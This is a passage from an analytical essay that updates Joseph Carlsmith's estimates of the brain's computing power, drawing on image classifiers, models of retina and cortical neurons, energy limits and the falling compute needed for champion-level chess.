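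But a longer list of abilities doesn't necessarily raise k proportionally. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while one estimate that Carlsmith cites, and treats as high, is that people can distinguish 30,000. ResNet-50 chooses its label in a final layer that multiplies 2,048 values by a set of weights for each category. With 30,000 categories, that layer would take about 61 million multiply-accumulates, or 1.5% of the network's total. The larger increase in computation would come from the earlier layers, if they had to extract finer detail to tell the new categories apart.

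Different visual tasks can also share those earlier layers. Researchers trained ViT-22B to classify pictures, froze its weights, and added small networks that used its output for other tasks. One version needed only about a million extra weights to label each part of a scene. The network added for video had 64 million, about 0.3% of ViT-22B's 22 billion.

Sharing one network's output across tasks has limits. When the team used ViT-22B's output to estimate distances in road scenes, a simple added layer came within about 10% of the true distance for 41% of the points, and a more elaborate addition did so for 70%. The frozen network's output contained much of the necessary information, but extracting it took further computation.

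Human vision also has shortcomings, which lower the standard a machine has to meet. Storrs noted that people don't see sharply or in full colour at the edge of their visual field, so some of vision's apparent richness is an illusion. In a 2018 experiment that Carlsmith cites, networks were over five percentage points more accurate than people on unaltered pictures shown for 200 milliseconds. Carlsmith still judged the human advantages more impressive overall.

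Kording also offered a reason to expect a low total. He estimated that vision takes up roughly half the brain, and thought much of it, such as finding objects and dividing a scene into parts, needed only modest compute. If so, the other half might not need much either. If ViT-22B could do everything the visual system does at ten images a second, its k would be 5,600, but with an f of one half the whole-brain estimate would be only about 1e14 FLOP/s, a tenth of the low end of Carlsmith's middle case. ViT-22B cannot do all of that, so this is not an estimate of the brain, but it shows why a k for all of vision should not be combined with an f that covers only image classification.

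### How far k has moved since 2020

The table below gives k for several standards, using EfficientNet-B2's 1 billion multiply-accumulates as the base. Each value is for a network that met the standard, so a smaller one might also meet it.

| Standard | Network | k |
|---|---|---|
| Largest BiT-M's accuracy on altered images | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 4 |
| Above average human accuracy on altered images | ViT-L | 60 |
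| 80% top-5 accuracy on ObjectNet | BiT-L | 100 |
| Locating and naming several objects | EfficientDet-D7 | 300 |
| Closest match to human classification in 2023 | ViT-22B | 5,600 |

For recognising altered images at a glance, k is now lower than the 100 in Carlsmith's middle case. CLIP comes close to the human average at a k of about 4, and ViT-L exceeds it at 60. Combined with the middle case's brain fraction, these values give estimates of 4e13 to 4e14 FLOP/s for CLIP and 6e14 to 6e15 FLOP/s for ViT-L, instead of 1e15 to 1e16. Most of that reduction was available by 2021, and some of it before Carlsmith published.

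For ObjectNet, there isn't good evidence for replacing 100 with a lower number. For vision as a whole, k hasn't been measured, and the factor of 1,000 in the high case is still a guess. ViT-22B's 5,600 doesn't show that the guess was too low, because its designers were testing the effects of scale, not looking for the smallest network that could do the task. Tan and Le ran that kind of search for ImageNet accuracy. A similar search for the smallest network that matches human accuracy on ObjectNet would help estimate k more than another record from a larger network.

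## Estimates built on machines that imitate neurons

Some researchers avoid guessing k and f by building a machine to predict the output of particular neurons and comparing its predictions with recordings. If the predictions are accurate enough, k is 1, and f is those neurons' share of the brain. The drawback is that the machine has to reproduce everything the neurons do, including anything that makes no difference to behaviour.

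### How the retina estimate rose

The retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, is a popular starting point because neuroscientists understand it unusually well. It sends its output to the brain through about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Moravec (1998) treated each of these cells as a detector of edges or motion in one small patch of the image. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions per detection, and he took the retina to process ten images a second:

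**1e6 cells × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second**

He then multiplied by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, which gave 1e14 for the whole brain.

Later estimates use neural networks that predict when ganglion cells fire, two of which Carlsmith discusses. In 2017, Batty and colleagues trained a two-layer recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, on recordings from primates. It captured about 80% of the variation that a model could in principle explain. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on recordings from salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of just over 0.7 with the recordings, while the retina's own reliability was 0.8.

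The 2019 network needs 22.4e9 FLOP/s to predict the responses of 2,500 cells at once, or about 9e6 per cell. Carlsmith rounds this to 1e7, so a million ganglion cells take 1e13 FLOP/s. The 2017 network needs about 1e5 FLOPs per 0.83-millisecond step, or roughly 1e8 FLOP/s. He assigns all of that to a single cell, so the retina's million ganglion cells take 1e14 FLOP/s.

He multiplies the estimate for the retina by a factor between 1,000 and 1,000,000 to get an estimate for the brain. Comparing numbers of neurons gives the lowest factor and comparing numbers of synapses gives the highest, with mass, volume and energy use in between.

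| Machine | Target | Operations per second, per ganglion cell | Whole retina | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's robot-vision routines | Edges and motion | 1e3 | 1e9 | 1e12–1e15 |
| Convolutional network, 2019 | Spikes of salamander cells | 1e7 | 1e13 | 1e16–1e19 |
| Recurrent network, 2017 | Spikes of primate cells | 1e8 | 1e14 | 1e17–1e20 |

The retina estimate therefore rose by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 during a period when software was improving.

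The size of the rise depends partly on how many cells share a network. Almost all of the 2019 network's compute goes into its first layer, whose output is shared by all the cells. Predicting one cell takes 2e10 FLOP/s, and predicting 2,500 takes only 12% more. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells. Dividing the compute among ten cells would give 2e9 FLOP/s per cell and 2e15 FLOP/s for the retina, 200 times Carlsmith's figure. He says he had no clear idea how to choose the number of cells.

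The estimate also depends on the length of the time step. The 2019 network uses steps of 10 milliseconds. With steps of that length, the 2017 network would also need about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell.

The biggest difference is in what the software has to reproduce. The retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to the light level and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. A network that predicts spikes has to capture any of these effects that appear in its recordings, as well as the timing of each spike, which Moravec's routines did not have to do. Hernandez and Brown could treat a fall in compute as progress because they held accuracy fixed. Nothing was held fixed between the retina estimates, so the rise does not mean that software got worse.

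Carlsmith still doubted that the retina's other functions could account for a factor of 10,000 or more, and suspected that the networks were larger than necessary. Their size depended on choices such as the input resolution, and researchers had not yet established how large a network the task required. He also compared the networks with image classifiers such as EfficientNet-B2, which uses about 1e10 FLOP/s at ten images a second, half as much as the 2019 network. The 2019 network takes in a black-and-white image 50 pixels wide, while EfficientNet-B2 takes in a colour image 260 pixels wide, probably detects edges along the way, and classifies the object.

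The retina researcher Markus Meister gave him another reason for doubt. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister says that compact "point neuron" models, which ignore a cell's shape, have predicted the retina's output well. A model of the whole retina would need at most one of these per cell, though he thought that regularities among the cells would allow a model that takes less computation. The retina has about 1e8 signalling cells, including photoreceptors. A simple spiking model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, so 1e8 of them would take 1.3e12 FLOP/s, not counting synapses. That is about an eighth of the lower network estimate, but the comparison is rough because nobody has matched the two approaches for accuracy on the same recordings.

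### Smaller models of one simulated neuron

Models of a neuron in the cortex provide a better test of Carlsmith's suspicion, because several of them have had to match the same target with the same accuracy. The target is a detailed simulation of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron with an elaborate tree of input branches called dendrites. The simulation solves thousands of equations for the electrical activity along these branches.

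Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the simulated cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the spikes arriving at its synapses. They used a temporal convolutional network, which computes each prediction from a sliding window of past input of fixed length. They also tried deep and wide fully connected networks, which lack this sliding window, but found none that fitted well. The convolutional network they chose, with seven layers of 128 channels, explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. For spikes, its AUC was 0.9911. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a randomly chosen millisecond without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

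The compute follows from the layer sizes. The first layer has 1,278 inputs, looks back 35 milliseconds and feeds 128 channels, and six more layers of 128 channels follow:

**1,278 × 35 × 128 + 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 9.2 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond**

This matches the 9.2 million weights that *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* gives for the network, since the network uses each weight once per millisecond. Carlsmith rounds the compute to 1e7 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron, so the whole brain, with 1e11 neurons, would need 1e21 FLOP/s. He lists this estimate as mechanistic, but it depends on software like a functional estimate, because it comes from the size of a trained network.

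*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much smaller model of the same simulated cell, called the ELM neuron. It keeps a running trace for each synapse, which changes when a spike arrives and then fades within a few milliseconds. Every millisecond, a small network with 40 hidden units uses the 1,278 traces and 20 memory values to update the memory values, each of which fades at its own learned rate. The model then computes the cell's voltage and the probability of a spike from the memory values.

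ELM reaches an AUC of 0.991 with 53,000 weights. Its layer sizes imply about 55,000 multiply-accumulates per millisecond, including those that update the traces. That is 170 times fewer than the convolutional network needs, which lowers the whole-brain figure to 5.5e18.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from the traces. The convolutional network has a separate set of weights for each of the 35 milliseconds of input it uses, while ELM needs only one set because the traces already summarise the recent past. This cuts the first layer's computation by a factor of 35. Using 40 hidden units instead of 128 channels cuts it by a further factor of about three.

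A variant called Branch-ELM uses the shape of the cell. It first adds up neighbouring synapses in 45 groups, which represent stretches of dendrite, and passes only the sums to the small network. It needs 8,100 weights and roughly 12,000 multiply-accumulates per millisecond. About three quarters of those operations update 4,500 synapse traces (the groups overlap, so most inputs appear more than once). Because all the traces fade at the same rate, a program could keep one trace per group and make exactly the same predictions with about 3,500 multiply-accumulates.

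| Model of the same cell | Weights | Multiply-accumulates per simulated millisecond | Whole-brain estimate (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network, 2020 | 9.2 million | 9.2 million | 9e20 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | about 270,000 | 3e19 |
| ELM, 2023 | 53,000 | about 55,000 | 5.5e18 |
| Branch-ELM, 2023 | 8,100 | about 12,000 | 1.2e18 |
| Branch-ELM with one trace per group | 8,100 | about 3,500 | 3.5e17 |

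All of these models reach an AUC of about 0.991, so the last column shows reductions at comparable accuracy. A strict count of FLOPs would double every figure.

Spieler and colleagues trained an LSTM for comparison, a standard recurrent network that dates from 1997. It uses about 35 times fewer weights than the convolutional network. LSTMs were already available in 2020, so the first 35-fold fall in the estimate required no new algorithm. The fall from 2020 to 2023 is therefore a poor measure of the pace of algorithmic progress.

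The simulation gives the highest estimate. Carlsmith guesses that it takes 1e10 FLOPs per millisecond, based loosely on how much faster the convolutional network ran, which would imply 1e24 FLOP/s for the brain. The estimate from the Branch-ELM that uses the least compute is more than six orders of magnitude lower, although it models the same cell.

These results weaken one of the main arguments for a very high estimate. Carlsmith's mechanistic range ends at 1e17 FLOP/s, but he cited the convolutional network as early evidence that computation in the dendrites might require far more. That network implied a figure 10,000 times the top of his range, while the smallest figure in the table is 3.5 times the top, or seven times on a strict count.

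All of the whole-brain figures also assume that every neuron takes as much computation to imitate as this one. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with relatively few synapses. But 1,278 inputs for each of 1e11 neurons comes to 1.3e14 synapses, which is near the bottom of the usual range for the brain, so scaling up by synapses instead of neurons would give a similar or somewhat higher total.

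### What a smaller model says about the neuron

When a small model matches a large one's accuracy, the large one's size was not a property of the neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues concluded from their seven-layer network that cortical neurons are "deep" processing units. But *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that their results with four layers were already close to their best. The number of layers also depends on the kind of network, since ELM has a single hidden layer that it reuses every millisecond.

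To learn more about the neuron, researchers can keep the kind of network fixed and change the cell, as Beniaguev and colleagues also did. A network with one hidden unit imitated a textbook "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, with an AUC of 0.997. They traced most of the pyramidal cell's extra complexity to its NMDA receptors, channels at the synapses whose current depends on the local voltage and lasts for tens of milliseconds. This helps explain why the pyramidal cell is harder to imitate than the textbook one, but not how many FLOPs either cell requires.

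Spieler and colleagues found something similar when they removed parts of their own model, ELM. It needed between 10 and 20 memory values for accurate predictions, and did much worse without its hidden layer. A simple integrate-and-fire model fitted to the same data scored only 0.912. So within this family of models, predicting the simulated cell accurately seems to require several slowly fading memories and some nonlinear mixing of inputs. Branch-ELM's success suggests that inputs within a short stretch of dendrite combine almost by plain addition. Its accuracy dropped when Spieler and colleagues ignored the order of the synapses along the dendrites, so the saving depends on the cell's real layout.

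Some of the remaining detail may not matter to how a brain works. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the Izhikevich model at 10 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond when run coarsely, and at hundreds or thousands when run more precisely. The model reproduces many firing patterns but isn't meant to predict every spike of a particular cell. If brains can work well enough with neurons that are only roughly like real ones, even Branch-ELM uses more computation than necessary.

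The accuracy threshold could also be too lenient. For a neuron that fires once a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per millisecond would add two false spikes a second, and a model with that rate can still score a high AUC. Nobody knows how such errors would build up across a network of billions of cells. All of these models imitate a simulation, so they inherit any mistakes in it. Spieler and colleagues warn that the size their model needs depends on what counts as a good enough fit.

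### Recorded neurons in the visual cortex

Models of recorded neurons avoid the last of these problems. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) studied V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in macaque monkeys. They alternated between recording neurons and training a model, so that each round of training could guide the next recordings. This produced a large model with 60 million parameters. An earlier version, Cowley (2023), reports that this model predicted V4 responses about 50% more accurately than the usual approach, which uses features from networks trained on tasks such as classifying images.

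Cowley and colleagues then compressed the large model into models of comparable accuracy with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer than the original. This is strong evidence that almost all of the large model's parameters were unnecessary for predicting these neurons' responses.

This does not justify dividing a whole-brain estimate by 5,000, because the number of parameters in a convolutional network does not determine how much compute it needs. In ELM, each weight is used in about one multiplication per time step, so the number of weights is a fair guide to compute. But a convolutional network reuses its weights across the image. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, but applying it at every position of a 112 × 112 grid takes about 113,000 multiply-accumulates. A model with 12,000 parameters could therefore need anything from tens of thousands of operations per image to more than 100 million,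 depending on where in the network its parameters are. The compression of V4 models supports Carlsmith's suspicion about size but does not give a new value for C.

Larger studies also find that extra size soon stops helping. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested more than 600 vision networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. For each network, they fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from the network's internal activity, then measured how well the predictions correlated with real responses to new images. Predictions improved with larger networks or more training, but levelled off in every dataset. Adding parameters helped less than adding training images, and stopped helping sooner.

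Because of the plateau, any estimate based on the largest models is fragile. ViT-L reached an average correlation of 0.539, while its smaller relative ViT-S reached 0.529 with less than a tenth of the compute per image. A functional estimate based on ViT-L would therefore be more than ten times higher than one based on ViT-S, although their correlations differ by only 0.01.

The biggest gains came from fitting the conversion formula to more brain recordings, not from using larger networks. Gokce and colleagues also trained some networks partly on brain data, which raised ViT-S's score for imitating neurons from 0.529 to 0.535 but lowered its accuracy at classifying images from 78.3% to 76.9%. Imitating neurons and doing the task are slightly different goals, even for the same network, so they may require different amounts of compute.

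*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in single neurons. It trained models on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice watching films and pictures. Making the models larger stopped helping beyond a moderate size, while more data kept improving models of every size. In language and image recognition, by contrast, data is plentiful and model size has been the main source of progress.

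Willeke and colleagues interpret the result as a shortage of data, not as evidence that a moderate-sized model captures all that these neurons do. A large model can't learn the finer details of a neuron's behaviour from a small dataset, so it has no advantage even if those details exist. The recordings also sampled each neuron only 6 to 14 times a second, far too slowly to test the millisecond timing that Beniaguev and colleagues modelled. With more and faster recordings, the best model of the visual cortex could be larger than today's, and estimates based on it would rise again.

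## Deciding whether the estimate is an upper bound

By Carlsmith's count, EfficientNet-B2 reaches 95% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with 1e9 FLOPs per image, so the task requires at most that much compute. For any fixed task, the lowest count that a known program has reached is an upper bound on what the task requires. Unless someone finds a mistake in the count, later programs can only lower this bound. CPUBone-B2 needed more compute for about the same accuracy in 2026, but that didn't raise the bound, because people can still run EfficientNet-B2.

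Carlsmith compares the reasoning to that of someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river but isn't sure they have enough bricks. They can count the bricks in the old bridge nearby or, if it is made of steel, try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, they may end up confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but they still won't know the minimum, because one example doesn't show the limits of bridge-building.

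The old bridge stands for the brain. A functional estimate is less direct, as if the builder counted the bricks in a small modern bridge that seems to match one arch of the old one, then multiplied by the number of arches.

Carlsmith also remarks that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is the minimum needed. One working program proves that an amount is enough, but proving that it is the minimum requires ruling out every program that would use less, including those nobody has written yet.

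Even for a single task, the bound holds only if the computer also has the other resources the program uses. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and fast enough data movement, but not an absurd amount of either, because memory can replace computation. A table listing the right label for every possible picture would need almost no FLOPs, but for colour pictures 260 pixels wide, the number of entries would be about 488,000 digits long, so nobody could build it. Milder trades of memory for computation are common. For example, chess programs can look up openings and endgames instead of calculating them.

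### From one task to the whole brain

Carlsmith wants a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any task the brain can perform. A single task that needs more would prove the number too low, and classifying photographs is not the most demanding thing people do. Extending the estimate from classifying photographs to the whole brain relies on k, f and the assumption that the rest of the brain takes about as many FLOP/s to match, per unit of capacity, as the part already estimated.

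| Error | Effect on the whole-brain estimate |
|---|---|
| The machine does less than the brain tissue matched with it, even after multiplying by k | Too low |
| The brain fraction f is too large | Too low |
| The rest of the brain takes more compute to match, per unit of capacity | Too low |
| The software uses more compute than the task needs | Too high |

Only wasteful software leaves an upper bound intact. The other three errors can push the estimate below what the brain's work really requires.

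The visual cortex does things that an image classifier doesn't. Its neurons keep learning, while a classifier's weights stay fixed after training. V1 can fill in the missing parts of a moving pattern, and in mice its response to the same picture depends on where the animal thinks it is in a virtual maze. If f counts tissue that does this work, k has to account for it too.

Correcting some of these omissions may raise the estimate only modestly. Carlsmith estimates that learning by gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, takes about twice as much computation as running a network with fixed weights, and several of the neuroscientists he consulted favoured figures in that range for the brain. But nobody knows how the brain learns, and its method may be quite unlike gradient descent.

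Errors in scaling can make the estimate too high or too low. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total, but only about 10% of its mass. An estimate scaled up by neuron count therefore assigns 80% of its FLOP/s to the cerebellum. If cerebellar neurons take very little compute to match, the whole-brain figure is up to five times too high. Within the cortex, scaling up from V1 by neuron count probably makes the estimate too low. In chimpanzees, V1 packs its neurons up to 3.5 times as densely as some other areas do. If the compute needed is proportional to the volume of tissue, a neuron elsewhere in the cortex takes more compute to match than one in V1.

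The same disagreement arises over the retina. It is less adaptable than the brain, has fewer connections, and passes signals mostly in one direction, all of which might reduce the computation needed to match it. Moravec argued instead that the retina evolved unusually dense computation because sight matters so much. Several retina researchers told Carlsmith that scaling up from the retina seemed reasonable.

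A rough formula shows how the errors combine when f is small:

**estimate / true requirement = w / (a × b × g)**

Here w is how many times more compute the software uses than necessary, a is how many times too small k is, b is how many times too large f is, and g is how many times more compute the rest of the brain requires per unit of capacity. The estimate is an upper bound as long as w is at least the product of a, b and g.

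Software progress reduces w but does not change a, b or g. Suppose that Inception-v4 used 100 times more compute than necessary, and that a, b and g multiply to 30. An estimate based on Inception-v4 would be about three times the true requirement, so it would be an upper bound. GhostNetV3 needs about 33 times less compute at this accuracy, so with the same k and f, the formula would give a tenth of the true requirement. GhostNetV3 gives a tighter upper bound on the compute needed for the task, but the resulting estimate for the brain is too low because the network no longer wastes enough compute to offset the other errors.

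The figure is always an upper bound on the computing power the task needs, but it is an upper bound on what the brain's work needs only if k, f and the scaling are conservative. Carlsmith tried to be conservative about f by going as low as 1% of V1, but he says that his largest k, 1,000, could be too small, so even his high estimate is a guess at an upper bound.

### Whether f has a value at all

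Choosing a low f to be conservative also assumes that f has a true value. Carlsmith's comparison with a wheelbarrow and a horse's legs puts this in doubt, because if no fraction is correct, a smaller one is no safer than a larger one.

One could define f by how many fewer neurons a region would need, or how much less energy it would use, if evolution rebuilt it to do everything it does now except classify objects. Carlsmith mentions questions of this kind and says they are hard to answer. This one has an answer in principle, but it might be close to zero. If grasping a cup and avoiding a branch already require the brain to separate objects from their backgrounds, dropping the ability to name them would save very little tissue. Dividing by such a small f would produce an enormous whole-brain figure, even though naming objects added only a little to work the brain was already doing.

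Measuring the share of neural firing that the task drives has the opposite problem. It would count all the shared work as classification, so f could be large even though the classifier does only some of that work.

An upper bound that doesn't depend on f would have to come from programs that together can do everything a person can do. Their combined FLOP/s would be enough to match a person's abilities, regardless of which parts of the brain do which tasks. This method requires no neuroscience, but it can't produce an estimate until the programs exist.

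### A figure that moves while the brain stays still

A broader objection is that the estimate can't measure the brain at all, because it changes when the brain doesn't. We can test this objection with a criterion from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he thought that any standard for rating a computing system should count each FLOP as one FLOP when applied to a machine that performs FLOPs. For example, a V100 graphics processor can do about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the standard should rate it at about 1e14 FLOP/s.

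Estimating computing power by counting parts fails this test. Carlsmith notes that a V100 has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 clock cycles per second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high.

The functional method can also underestimate how much computing a system does. Suppose a V100 uses all of its 1e14 operations per second to run Inception-v4, which takes 1.3e10 operations per image. It will classify about 7,700 images a second. Someone who saw only the answers, and had EfficientNet-B2 for comparison, would calculate that 7.7e12 operations per second are enough to produce them. With GhostNetV3, the figure would be about 3e12. Both are correct upper bounds on the compute needed to replace the V100 at this job, but they are 13 and 33 times lower than the number of operations the V100 performs. The second estimate is lower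 than the first only because software improved.

Some upper bounds on the brain's computing power don't depend on software. By Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7e21 bits a second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, which would limit a computer running on 20 watts to about 1e21 FLOP/s.

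This is still not a strict limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because the brain may not work by anything like ordinary FLOPs. In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the old bridge is brick, it can't have more than 100,000 bricks. But if it is steel, it may have used much less mortar for the same strength, so we can infer little from the amount of mortar about how many bricks would be needed to replace it.

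Christiano argued instead that the brain is unlikely to use energy efficiently enough to exceed his upper bound. He was willing to bet that it uses at least ten molecules of ATP, the fuel of cells, for the equivalent of one FLOP. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most 1e20 of these molecules a second, and Christiano was very confident that 1e20 FLOP/s would be enough. New image classifiers won't change that number, but it is at least ten thousand times higher than Carlsmith's middle case, so it is much less useful for choosing between the estimates that people take seriously.

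### Whether falling figures could settle near the brain's efficiency

The best reply to the objection is that upper bounds can fall while the quantity they bound stays the same. If programs keep improving, the estimate for a task will approach the least compute that any program could use. If the brain's own method uses close to that minimum, the estimate will also end up close to the compute the brain uses for the task.

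Sorting algorithms are already close to a proven minimum. Any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than about 19.0 million, so later work on sorting could not have reduced the number of comparisons by more than about 2.5%.

Christiano expects the brain to have reached this stage at some of its tasks. He thinks that for at least one task, on some inputs, the brain uses a method that is within a factor of 10 to 100 of the most efficient one possible and that takes up a substantial part of the brain's resources. He compares the brain to a computer from the 1960s, and expects that many of that computer's algorithms, such as those for sorting, were already nearly as efficient as possible.

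His other example is deciding whether a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables can ever be true. The crude method tries all 2ⁿ combinations. Much faster methods exist for many formulas, but computer scientists roughly agreed that no method does much better on every formula. Christiano argues that because people can face a huge variety of tasks and inputs, the brain would probably have some near-optimal methods even if such methods were rare.

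This is a reasonable argument that such tasks exist, but it doesn't identify one. Nobody has proved a useful minimum for the computation needed to recognise objects in photographs, so a long pause in the ImageNet record could mean that programs are close to the limit or that engineers have been working on something else. Carlsmith also attributes only a small part of the brain to image classification, so the task doesn't meet the second half of Christiano's condition. A 10- to 100-fold gap is about as large as the whole software correction since 2016.

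Christiano's argument also depends on a standard of similarly useful performance across everything the brain might encounter, while the ImageNet figure comes from one set of test photographs. A program can use close to the minimum computing power needed to pass a test and still fall far short of human vision.

### Multiplication and chess

Multiplication shows that reaching the minimum is not enough. A computer multiplies two 32-bit numbers in one FLOP, so the estimate can't fall any further. People calculate extremely slowly. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998) puts human general-purpose calculation below one instruction per second, and the Foresight Institute, which promotes work on future technologies, has published a figure of about 0.01 operations per second for someone using pencil and paper.

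Suppose matching a person's arithmetic takes 0.01 FLOP/s. To get a whole-brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s from it, f would have to be 1e-17. One neuron is about 1e-11 of the brain's neurons, so arithmetic would have to occupy a millionth of a neuron. The estimate from multiplication is stable but useless as a measure of the brain's computing power, because the brain is very bad at multiplying.

Chess is a better test because the brain is much better at it and the computing power needed to match a champion has fallen a long way. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec rated its chess chips as the equivalent of 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 3e12 instructions per second. He estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, about 30 times more, by scaling up from the retina. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply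 his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the match supported his estimate.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes a test of how much computing power a modern chess program needs to play as well as Kasparov. His Elo rating, which is calculated from game results, was about 2850. The test used Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, and limited the number of positions it could search. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating at an estimated 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 1994 desktop computer. Moravec's figure for Deep Blue is about 44,000 times higher.

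The conversion from positions to MIPS was rough. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), by the same tester, used measured program speeds instead and moved the date to 1997, when, according to Moravec, a personal computer ran at a little over 100 MIPS. The reduction in computing power relative to Deep Blue is then still a factor of tens of thousands.

The newer post also lists how Stockfish 8's rating fell as it searched fewer positions:

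| Positions searched per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.09 million | 3205 |
| 136,500 | 2977 |
| 68,300 | 2802 |
| 17,100 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Interpolating gives about 83,000 positions per move for a rating of 2850. At three minutes a move, roughly the pace of the 1997 match, that is about 460 positions a second. The post's benchmarks put a 1989 computer at 1,000 positions a second, so even 1997 may be too late a date. But memory would have been a problem on such an old machine, and ratings from games between programs don't translate exactly into human ratings.

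Later programs need to search even less. Zhukov (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, a discussion among chess programmers, suggests that Stockfish probably becomes superhuman at around 100 positions a second. Deep Blue searched 200 million a second in 1997, according to Coding Horror's *Chess*. Recent versions of Stockfish evaluate each position with a small neural network, which takes more computation. But even if each position took 100 times as much computation as one of Deep Blue's, the total per second would be 20,000 times smaller. According to the 2026 announcement of Stockfish 18, the program beats any human even on old or low-end hardware.

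Better algorithms explain only part of the fall from Deep Blue, because Deep Blue relied on special chips that searched enormous numbers of positions by fairly simple rules. The 2021 post finds a lead of about ten years over the best programs for personal computers, which reached Kasparov's level around 2006.

Replacing Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS with 68 MIPS in Moravec's calculation gives about 2,000 MIPS for the whole brain, only twice the 1,000 MIPS he had estimated for the retina alone. Keeping the brain at 100 million MIPS would require Kasparov's efficiency at chess to be about 1/1,500,000 instead of 1/30. Choosing the efficiency afterwards can make chess agree with any brain estimate, so the agreement Moravec found in 1997 came from the state of chess software that year.

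The chess figures show signs of approaching a floor. In the table, cutting the search sixteenfold from 17.5 million positions lowers playing strength by 97 points, while the same cut from 68,300 positions lowers it by 899. The 2020 post predicted that future programs would gain less than a factor of 1,000 over older ones on slow machines, because no program can do much with very little computing power. But if the computing power needed for champion-level chess levels off near today's figures, it will still be thousands of times below any serious estimate of the brain's computing power. Either Kasparov used only a tiny part of his brain on chess or, as seems far more likely, his brain played chess far less efficiently than a program can.

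The two examples show that we can't apply Christiano's conclusion to a task just because programs for it exist. They don't refute his argument, which requires only that the brain be efficient at some tasks. Carlsmith prefers vision because evolution shaped brains for it and not for board games. This makes it more likely that the brain is efficient at vision, but it doesn't give us a number.

### Which kind of compute the estimate tracks

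Carlsmith describes four things people can mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain. The first is the compute needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method. The second also requires the method to resemble the brain's. The third instead requires that people could find the method with a realistic amount of engineering and training. The fourth covers other analogies with computers, which he thinks either reduce to one of the first two or raise new problems.

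He finds a brain-like standard hard to define because similarity comes in degrees. A digital computer can be correctly described at many levels, from transistors to arithmetic circuits to whole programs. Christiano points out that if any level will do, the condition excludes almost nothing. At a high enough level, a program could count as brain-like just because it divides its work between two halves, as the brain's hemispheres do, and it could use the most efficient methods available for everything else. Requiring similarity at a low level leads to the opposite mistake, as in the transistor count for the V100.

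The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that the brain has one correct computational description. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019*, she says that different models will reproduce different behaviour, under different conditions and to different degrees of accuracy, so a researcher must first choose what to reproduce. She also notes that proteins in the brain simply interact, whereas a computer may need a great deal of calculation to simulate them. She thinks a model containing only the processes that matter for thinking might need little computing power, but nobody has a reliable way to identify those processes.

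If Christiano is right that the brain is close to optimal at some demanding task, an estimate that allows any method should be about the same as one that allows only brain-like methods. Otherwise, the two estimates could differ greatly, as they do for multiplication.

A dated functional estimate follows the third idea most closely. EfficientNet-B2's 1e9 FLOPs is how much compute a method known by 2019 used. It is also an upper bound on the least compute with which any method could do the task. It gives almost no information about how much compute a brain-like method would need, except perhaps when researchers have built the network to imitate neurons.

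In 1997, people needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov because the best method they had found required one. The task itself needed no more computing power then than it does now. A desktop computer of the time could have done it with the right program, but people had not yet found the methods to write it.

This also answers the objection that the estimate changes while the brain does not. The objection refutes the claim that the figure measures the brain, but a figure for the best known method should change between 2019 and 2026 if people found a better method in that time. Leaving out the year makes the estimate look like a fact about brains.

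### What happens to Carlsmith's weak inference

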